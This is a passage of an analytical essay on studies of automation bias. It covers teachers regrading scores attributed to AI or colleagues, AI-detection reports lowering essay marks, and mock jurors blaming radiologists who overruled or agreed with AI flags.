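fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

If a teacher raises a harsh score of 5 to 7, the gap is |7 − 8| = 1. If she keeps the 5, the gap is 3. A grade of 9 would also give a gap of 1, because the measure is an absolute difference.

| The grade of 5 was | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade |
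|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap after a harsh grade was 22% larger with the AI label, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers, such as their age and how generously they had graded an earlier exercise. In that model, the AI label lowered the student's grade by an average of 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

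After a lenient grade, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide (from −0.63 to 0.41) and includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades when they analysed all the teachers together, which is some evidence that the direction of the error matters.

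The researchers registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. However, the public part of the plan, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a comparison of the two labels among 600 teachers and does not mention analysing harsh and lenient grades separately. The result for harsh grades would be more convincing if another team predicted and replicated it.

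Teachers left much of the error in place whether the grade was labeled as a colleague's or an AI's, even though they could have found the fair grade by counting the correct parts. Assuming few of them overshot the fair grade, they raised the harsh 5 to an average of about 6.6 when it came from a colleague and 6.4 when it came from an AI. They lowered the lenient 5 only to about 3.9 or 3.8.

Some teachers may have had other reasons for not giving a 2 or an 8. In their comments, several said that grades should take account of a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. The fairness gap therefore measures how far teachers departed from the checklist, which doesn't always mean they missed a mistake.

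### Why a harsh AI grade might survive

After grading, the teachers rated the original grader on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The AI label might change how able the grader seems, which might change how much of the error a teacher leaves uncorrected. The "indirect effect" is the product of these two effects.

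The indirect effect through ability was 0.218 points, which the researchers describe as 73% of the total effect of 0.30. The indirect effect through responsibility was 0.143 points, or 47%. These can't be separate shares of the effect, because they add up to 120%. They probably overlap, since a teacher who thinks a grader is capable is also likely to think it responsible. The direct and indirect effects for ability also add up to 0.34 instead of 0.30, and ability's share of 0.34 would be 64%.

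A more serious problem is that the explanation conflicts with the teachers' ratings. Goulas and colleagues argue that the AI label made the grader seem more competent, so teachers left more of its harsh grade in place. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, after both harsh and lenient grades. Megalokonomou said the same in an interview for Dolan's (2026) *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If the AI seemed less able, the indirect effect can be positive only if teachers left more of the error when they thought less of the grader, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. The adjusted ratings may differ from the raw ones, but the paper's main text does not resolve the conflict.

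The order of the questions is also a problem. A teacher who has just left a 5 almost unchanged has a reason to rate whoever gave it as competent, so the grade could have influenced the rating. Goulas and colleagues accept that the analysis is only suggestive. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the label affected harsh grades than it does for any explanation of why.

It also gives little reason to think that familiarity with technology protects reviewers. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on older, less educated or less confident teachers. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether these groups really differ.

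### A report that a student may have used AI

Software can also affect a grade without suggesting one. Universities use detection programs that estimate how much of a student's paper an AI wrote. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese-language paper on online education, along with a report from an invented detection program. The report put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%. About half of each group also saw four ordinary but formulaic sentences marked in red, which the report pointed out.

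| Report | Mark out of 100 | Suspicion that AI was involved | Intention to intervene (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, no highlighting | 73.3 | 2.23 | 3.40 |
| 7%, red highlighting | 71.9 | 2.92 | 3.72 |
| 87%, no highlighting | 60.6 | 5.93 | 4.89 |
| 87%, red highlighting | 51.6 | 6.35 | 5.66 |

When the report gave 87%, the paper scored 12.7 points lower without highlighting and 20.3 points lower with it. Teachers who saw the higher figure were also more inclined to ask for revisions, remind the student of the rules on AI, or ask how the student had written the paper.

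Red highlighting lowered the mark by a further 9 points when the report gave 87%, but its effect on the mark was not statistically significant when the report gave 7%. At 7%, it still lowered teachers' ratings of the paper's language from 5.73 to 5.19 out of 7. A teacher who already suspects AI may read a stock phrase as evidence, much as Fischhoff's readers found some facts more important once they knew how a war had ended. The red sentences came with different wording in the report, so colour may not explain the whole effect.

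A teacher with good reason to think that an AI wrote a paper may reasonably give the student less credit for originality. But ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, from 4.49 to 3.53 without highlighting, even though its argument is equally well organised whoever wrote it. Teachers' ratings of originality, language and structure were so closely related that they may mostly reflect one overall impression of the paper. If so, suspicion about who wrote it affected teachers' judgment of how good it was.

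Du and colleagues excluded 18 of the 232 people who responded. One criterion could have removed teachers who thought an AI had probably written the paper but still rated it highly, and they are the ones who best resisted the report's influence on their marks. The researchers later put four of the 18 back and got similar results. Even if the other 14 had all seen 87% without highlighting and given the paper 73, that group's average would have risen by less than three points, so the exclusions can't explain most of the effect.

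The contrast between 7% and 87% was deliberately extreme, and only 16 of the teachers had used a detection program before. No teacher marked the paper without a report, so we don't know how much of the gap came from 87% lowering marks and how much from 7% reassuring teachers. Du and colleagues recommend that teachers assess a paper before opening the report, much as face examiners can judge a pair of faces before seeing its score.

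### Anchoring on a score or deferring to a machine

A reviewer who stays too close to an earlier score may be anchoring on it, which can happen whether a person or a machine gave the score. A reviewer who specially defers to machines would stay closer to a score because a machine gave it.

To separate the influence of any earlier grade from extra deference to AI, researchers need to compare groups that see no score, a person's score, and the same score from a machine. Suppose teachers give the exercise worth 8 an average of 7.6 when they see no earlier grade, 6.6 after a colleague's 5, and 6.4 after an AI's 5. The influence of having any earlier grade is then 1.0 point, and the extra deference to AI is 0.2. The 6.6 and 6.4 are close to the averages in the Greek experiment, but the 7.6 is invented because every teacher in that experiment saw a 5.

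Examiners influenced one another's marks long before AI could grade. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark 200 British exam scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing these considerably changed how closely the examiners' marks agreed with each other and with the originals. In *Are Moderators Moderate?*, Garry, McCool and O'Neill describe an experiment with politics exams in which moderators who saw a first mark stayed closer to it than two independent markers were to each other.

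Closer agreement could mean that the second examiner deferred to the first, but *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* points out that the first examiner's notes might also help the second find the right mark. The Greek experiment largely avoids this ambiguity because the 5 was wrong and teachers had a list of the correct parts.

The same Greek team has designed a follow-up in which some teachers see no AI grade. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes plans for three groups of about 500 teachers each: no suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short explanation. Some of the suggested grades are wrong. Comparing the groups would show how much an AI grade influences teachers, but not whether a colleague's grade would influence them just as much, which a fourth group could test.

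Earlier evidence suggests that people often respond to a human expert's prediction much as they do to an algorithm's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared the two in three studies in the Netherlands. In the first, people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A second study found the same.

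The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, with civil servants, also found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. It did not find the ethnic bias, perhaps because a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more careful.

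Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias, but they use a narrower test than Jovchevski and colleagues, whose definition can include a person who would have followed a human expert just as readily. Such a person could still be relying too much on both sources.

Training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the United States Military Academy are less susceptible to it than the general public. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so this is only weak evidence that training would help other officials.

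The harsh AI grades in Greece are therefore an exception that needs explaining. The lenient grades fit the Dutch results, and so do the experiments in which it made no significant difference whether misleading text was attributed to an AI or a human. The evidence so far suggests that any extra deference to machines is small or limited to certain situations. There is better reason to expect reviewers to stay close to any earlier score. A fraud supervisor might be swayed about as much by a colleague's note as by a software flag. Software could still do more damage, because one faulty program can produce the same wrong result on thousands of claims.

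### How to test recall with the same materials

None of these experiments tested reviewers' recall of a judgment they had made before seeing the score. Du and colleagues asked teachers to recall the percentage the report had shown, but only to check that they had noticed it.

To turn the Greek experiment into a memory test, researchers could have teachers grade exercises before seeing any other grade. The teachers would then see a 5 on some of the exercises, from either a colleague or an AI, and try to recall their own first grades a few weeks later. If a teacher first gave a 7, saw a 5 and recalled giving a 6.5, her shift index would be (6.5 − 7) ÷ (5 − 7) = 0.25. Exercises without a second grade would serve as the control. If the average shift were larger after AI grades than after colleagues' grades, that would be evidence that machines have a special effect on memory. Researchers can't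 infer such an effect from how well reviewers correct mistakes.

The list of correct parts would have to be removed, at least during the recall test, because a teacher who had forgotten her grade could count the correct parts and work out a new one. The paper used by Du and colleagues would work better because it has no correct mark to calculate. Teachers could mark it, record how strongly they suspected AI, and only then see the report. Weeks later, researchers would ask them to recall their original mark, how suspicious they had been, and which sentences had seemed odd on first reading. Some teachers might pick the sentences that the report had highlighted and believe they had noticed these themselves. If a student appealed, such a teacher could sincerely testify that she had been suspicious before she opened the report.

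Doctors may be easier to test, because researchers have already recorded their first judgments. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish primary care physicians made decisions about described cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a diagnostic result. Some physicians saw the result presented as an AI prediction, and others saw it presented as the result of a common dipstick test with the same accuracy. A similar study could ask the physicians a few weeks later what they had first decided.

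## Mock jurors judging a radiologist whom the AI contradicted

The teachers in Greece could correct a wrong grade by looking at the student's answers. Jurors in a malpractice case have a harder job, because they must decide whether a radiologist was careless to call a scan normal for a patient who turned out to be ill. If the hospital used AI, they may also learn that the software flagged the scan and she overruled it.

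Researchers have used invented lawsuits to test how knowing that an AI contradicted a radiologist affects jurors. These experiments measured blame rather than memory, because the participants judged someone else's decision and had no earlier judgment of their own to recall.

### Five versions of the same mistake

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment published in 2025 by Brown radiology researcher Michael Bernstein (not the Bernstein who studies hindsight bias) and his colleagues. They gave each of 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or cancer in the chest of a patient who died after treatment was delayed.

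Each case came in five versions, and each participant read only one. They then answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table shows how many answered no, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants learned about the AI | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, cancer |
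|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The 1% is a false omission rate, the share of scans the AI marks as normal that contain an abnormality. The 50% is a false discovery rate, the share of the AI's flags that are false alarms.

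Compared with the version that did not mention AI, the share of mock jurors who sided against the radiologist rose when the AI flagged the problem the radiologist had missed, by 16.6 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points in the cancer case. Both increases were statistically significant. When the AI also missed the problem, the share fell slightly in both cases, but neither decrease was significant.

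The patient came to harm in every version, so all the participants knew how the case had ended. Outcome bias, which here means judging the radiologist more harshly because the patient was harmed, may partly explain why 56.3% blamed her when there was no AI. It can't by itself explain why people blamed her more in one version than in another. Measuring it would have required a version in which the patient recovered.

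In the brain bleed case, telling mock jurors that half the AI's flags were wrong cut the share who sided against the radiologist by 24 percentage points, and telling them the 1% figure cut it by 16. In the cancer case, the reductions were only about 6 and 7 points. Each version of that case had roughly 136 mock jurors, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The evidence that disclosure helps radiologists therefore comes mainly from the brain bleed case. Bernstein and his team suggest that people may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

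### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same team then tested whether the order of events matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors wanted to give t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a brain bleed much worse, so they ordered a CT scan first. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received t-PA and suffered irreversible brain damage.

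In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. Of the 142 mock jurors given this version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, she read the scan without the AI, saw the flag, and read the scan again. Of the 140 mock jurors given that version, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The gap of almost 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but with groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 points.

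AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that blame after the double reading was close to its level without AI in the earlier experiment. The single reading produced almost the same result (74.7%) as the correct flag had in that experiment (72.9%), which makes both findings more credible.

The reason the extra reading helped is less clear. In both versions, the radiologist looked at the scan knowing about the flag and still saw no bleeding, so she responded equally to the warning. Jurors may have given her credit for forming her own opinion first, or just for spending more time on the scan. They may also have reasoned that a bleed she missed twice must have been hard to see. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the study did not explore the reasons. A third version, in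 which she read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would show whether the timing or the number of readings mattered.

Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist record an opinion before she sees the flag. But it might make her reluctant to change her mind, and a lower risk of being blamed doesn't mean she will miss fewer bleeds.

### When a flag justifies more blame

Some of the additional blame may be reasonable. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) argues that hindsight bias about other people has a "rational twin". An outcome can be good evidence of what somebody knew if that person could have known more than the jury does and now can't or won't reveal all of it. Hedden makes a similar point about a train derailment. A railway employee has years of first-hand observations that nobody can fit into a briefing for jurors, so the derailment is some evidence that there were warning signs.

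The mock jurors read about the scan but never saw it. A correct flag gave them two reasons to blame the radiologist more. It suggested that the bleed had left visible signs, since software could detect them. It also warned the radiologist, which gave her reason to look again carefully or ask a colleague.

If jurors followed the first reason consistently, they should have excused her when the AI also missed the bleed. Suppose 200 patients have brain bleeds, half of them easy to see and half hard. The AI catches 95 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. Before jurors hear about the AI, they should think there is a 50% chance that the bleed was easy to see. A correct flag should raise this to 66%, because 95 of the 145 bleeds the AI catches are easy, but a miss should lower it to 9%, because only 5 of the 55 it misses are easy.

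The jurors' verdicts showed the opposite pattern. In the brain bleed case, a flag from the AI raised blame by 16.6 points, but a miss lowered it by only 6.3. The comparison is rough because a verdict doesn't directly measure how visible a juror thought the bleed was, and the sample was too small to rule out a fall of as much as 18 points after a miss. The warning could also explain part of the increase after a flag. Still, giving the radiologist so little credit for the AI's miss is harder to justify than blaming her more for overruling a correct flag.

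Jurors gave the radiologist credit for the AI also missing the bleed when they learned that only 1% of the AI's "normal" results were wrong. An error that rare suggests the bleed was hard to see. But a 1% false omission rate doesn't by itself show that the AI is good at finding bleeds. If one scan in 100 contained a bleed, a program that called every scan normal would have the same rate.

Bernstein offers a different explanation, that people think AI is "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn it makes mistakes. This fits the effect of the 50% false discovery rate well but the 1% figure less well, since jurors in that version already knew the AI had made a mistake and the number made it look more reliable.

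### How much one flag is worth

Jurors who don't know an AI's false alarm rate have to guess it, and they know that this flag was right, which the radiologist did not know when she read the scan. Hindsight could therefore make the flag seem like stronger evidence than it was at the time, even if jurors judge the scan itself fairly.

Even accurate software can be wrong in many of the cases it flags. In an invented example, a hospital scans 10,000 people with suspected strokes, and 500 of them have a brain bleed. The AI flags 450 of the people with a bleed and 450 of the 9,500 without one. It classifies 95% of the scans correctly, but its false discovery rate is 450 ÷ 900, or 50%. If only 100 people had bleeds, software with the same error rates would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag about 469 others, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong.

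Even with a false discovery rate of 50%, the flag is useful. In the first hospital, it raises the chance of a bleed from 5% to 50%. Suppose the radiologist misses one bleed in ten, whether or not the AI has flagged it, and never reports a bleed that isn't there. Without AI, she would call 9,550 scans normal, and 50 of those (about 0.5%) would contain a bleed. Of the 900 flagged scans, she would call 495 normal, and 45 of those (about 9%) would contain a bleed. A 9% risk might well justify a second opinion before anyone gives the patient t-PA.

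On these figures, a radiologist who overruled the flag without any further check would deserve somewhat more blame than one who had no AI, even though half the flags are false. Yet jurors who knew the 50% rate blamed her slightly less than jurors who read about no AI (48.8% against 56.3%, not a significant difference). Perhaps they took the rate to mean that the AI was guessing. A fairer explanation would add that a flagged scan was ten times as likely as the average scan to contain a bleed. Disclosing the error rate probably stopped jurors from overrating the flag, but it may also have led some to dismiss evidence they should have considered.

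Blaming radiologists too much for overruling AI would also harm patients. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". He expects this to lead to unnecessary tests, anxiety and higher costs for patients. In the example above, a radiologist who never overruled the AI would report bleeds in 450 people who had none, and some of them might go without a drug they needed.

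Medical training may not remove the tendency to blame doctors for rejecting AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed ratings from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians represented the medical experts whose opinions often decide such cases in German courts. Everyone read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

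When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated the doctor as less reasonable for rejecting its advice. Rejecting it meant giving an unusual dose, which could explain the lower ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues' results also allow a comparison between doctors who gave the same unusual dose. American adults rated this decision 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. The gap was larger among German physicians, at about three-quarters of a point, and almost absent among German adults without medical training. The physicians may have had good reason to rate the decisions differently, since a doctor has a stronger case for departing from usual practice if a second source supports it.

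### An AI run only after the patient came to harm

In all these cases, the doctor had the AI's output before deciding. A lawyer could instead run new software on an old scan after the patient has fallen ill. If the software flags it, the flag may still be evidence that the scan showed something, but the radiologist can't have been careless in ignoring a warning they never received.

The legal standard depends on the radiologist's situation at the time. AJMC reports that participants in the second mock-jury experiment first read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge ordinarily used "under the circumstances of the case". Those circumstances do not include a flag that did not yet exist. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that the question is what a reasonable physician would have done, and that he doesn't expect courts to treat an AI's answer as the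 standard of care.

A late flag is also weaker evidence if the lawyer can choose the software. Suppose five programs each independently mark a third of the cancers that radiologists missed. The chance that at least one marks a given missed cancer is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Real programs probably tend to find the same cancers, so the true figure would be lower, but a jury that hears only about the successful program will still get a misleading impression. The lawyer should have to disclose every program that examined the scan, and how often each one flags healthy patients.

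Jurors might never learn that AI was involved. The Health Care Blog's *Could Artificial Intelligence Destroy Radiology by Litigation Claims* (2017) raised the possibility that people would use AI to search old scans for mistakes and then hire a human expert to confirm them. The court would see one radiologist disagreeing with another, although the expert would have known where to look.

A proposed American rule would not have dealt with this. The text quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* would require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability requirements for expert testimony only if a party offered it without an expert witness. A lawyer who hired an expert to confirm the AI's finding could fall outside the rule. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the rule back for revision and further study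 in June 2026. A month earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

No published experiment appears to have tested how jurors respond to an AI that nobody ran until after the harm. The nearest evidence is about doctors who had a computer aid but didn't use it. Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, found that people did not rate a physician as significantly less competent for leaving an available aid unused, but gave low ratings to one who consulted the aid and ignored its advice. This suggests that people blame doctors more for rejecting advice than for never receiving it, which would favour a radiologist who had no AI flag when reading the scan.

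But a lawyer who ran the AI after the fact could also show the jury what it flagged. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's warning that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained radiologist for missing an abnormality they can see themselves once someone has pointed it out. A box drawn by software would point it out very clearly. Researchers could test this by telling one group of mock jurors that the AI flagged the scan before the radiologist read it, and another that a lawyer ran the same AI two years later. Any additional blame in the second group could not be for ignoring a warning, because the radiologist never received one.

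### What a real trial might change

The mock jurors read a short written case and answered alone. In the first experiment, about half of them blamed the radiologist even when the AI had also missed the bleed. Real jurors listen to competing experts, may see the scan, and discuss the evidence before reaching a verdict. Discussion might expose a weak argument about the AI, or it might spread one juror's belief that the software is nearly always right.

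In an older experiment with a more realistic trial, a computer aid had less influence. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, asked jury-eligible adults to watch a malpractice trial on DVD. The doctor had to decide whether to operate on a patient with possible appendicitis. In some versions he used a diagnostic aid, the Alvarado score, but this made no difference to whether jurors thought he had met the standard of care. They were more likely to side with him if his decision fitted the patient's symptoms. Among jurors who found against him, however, those who had seen him go against the aid wanted a harsher punishment than those who had seen him follow it.

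The trial gave jurors the patient's symptoms, so they could judge the decision without relying on the aid. Bernstein's participants had no comparable evidence about how visible the bleed was, which may be why the AI's opinion influenced them so much. If so, an AI flag should influence jurors less in a trial where several radiologists explain what was visible on the scan. But people may also expect more of AI now than they did of a scoring system in 2008.

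Another early study found almost the reverse of Bernstein's pattern. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge doctors whose patients had done badly. Doctors who agreed with a computer aid, or followed it against their own opinion, received less blame than doctors who had no aid. Doctors who defied the aid received about as much blame as those without one. In Bernstein's 2025 study, defying the AI increased blame, and agreeing with it gave little protection unless jurors knew its error rate. The penalty for overruling a computer clearly varies, but the studies differ in too many ways to show whether attitudes have changed.

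Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. A hospital that expects jurors to punish a radiologist for overruling AI may pay more to settle, whether or not real jurors would do so. Lawyers could therefore give these percentages more weight than experiments with short written cases justify.

The experiments also do not show how well jurors remember the evidence. Bernstein's participants had only a short case to remember, and the researchers did not test their recall. Real jurors may deliberate days after hearing the testimony. By then, a juror who knows that the AI flagged the scan might remember an expert calling the bleed "obvious" when the expert had called it "faint".
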